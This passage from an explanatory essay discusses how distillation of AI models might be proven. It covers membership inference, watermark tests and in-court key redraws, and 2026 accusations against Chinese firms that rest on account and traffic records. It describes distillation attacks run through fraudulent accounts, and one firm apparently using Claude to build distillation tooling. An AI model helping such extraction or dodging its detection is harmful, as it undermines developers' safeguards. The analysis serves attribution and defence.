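Rezaei and Liu argue that membership inference could help investigators gather further evidence but shouldn't serve as proof on its own, the way a DNA match might. A watermark test could also help them by giving a judge a reason to order an inspection. In Rezaei and Liu's imagined trial, the accused company may generate some of its counterexamples at random in court. A company accused on the basis of a random-key test could similarly ask the expert to draw new keys in court and repeat the whole procedure. If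 many of those keys scored as high as the real one, the accusation would fail.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

None of the main public accusations of distillation in 2026 cited a watermark found in an accused company's model. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Lawfare reported that Google also described an attack in terms of queries, about 100,000 to its Gemini models.

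On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The evidence summarised in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) concerns accounts and traffic, such as similar payment details across accounts and up to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected accounts, to make the answers less useful for training rather than to recognise them later.

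Anthropic's September accusations against seven companies also relied on its own records. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and reported that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

The dates may explain why Anthropic cited no watermark. It promised text watermarks for models launched from 2 August 2026 and later extended them to older models, but all the exchanges it counted in September took place before August. Those answers probably carried no watermark, so a test for one would find no evidence against the companies even if they had trained on every answer.

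Account records can show who collected Claude's answers, which a watermark test cannot. The records are weaker evidence that a company then trained a particular model on those answers, unless it also used Claude to run the training. If the answers were collected after the watermark was introduced, a test of the new model could supply that evidence, but only if Anthropic could show that the watermark's trace didn't come from Claude-edited text on the web.
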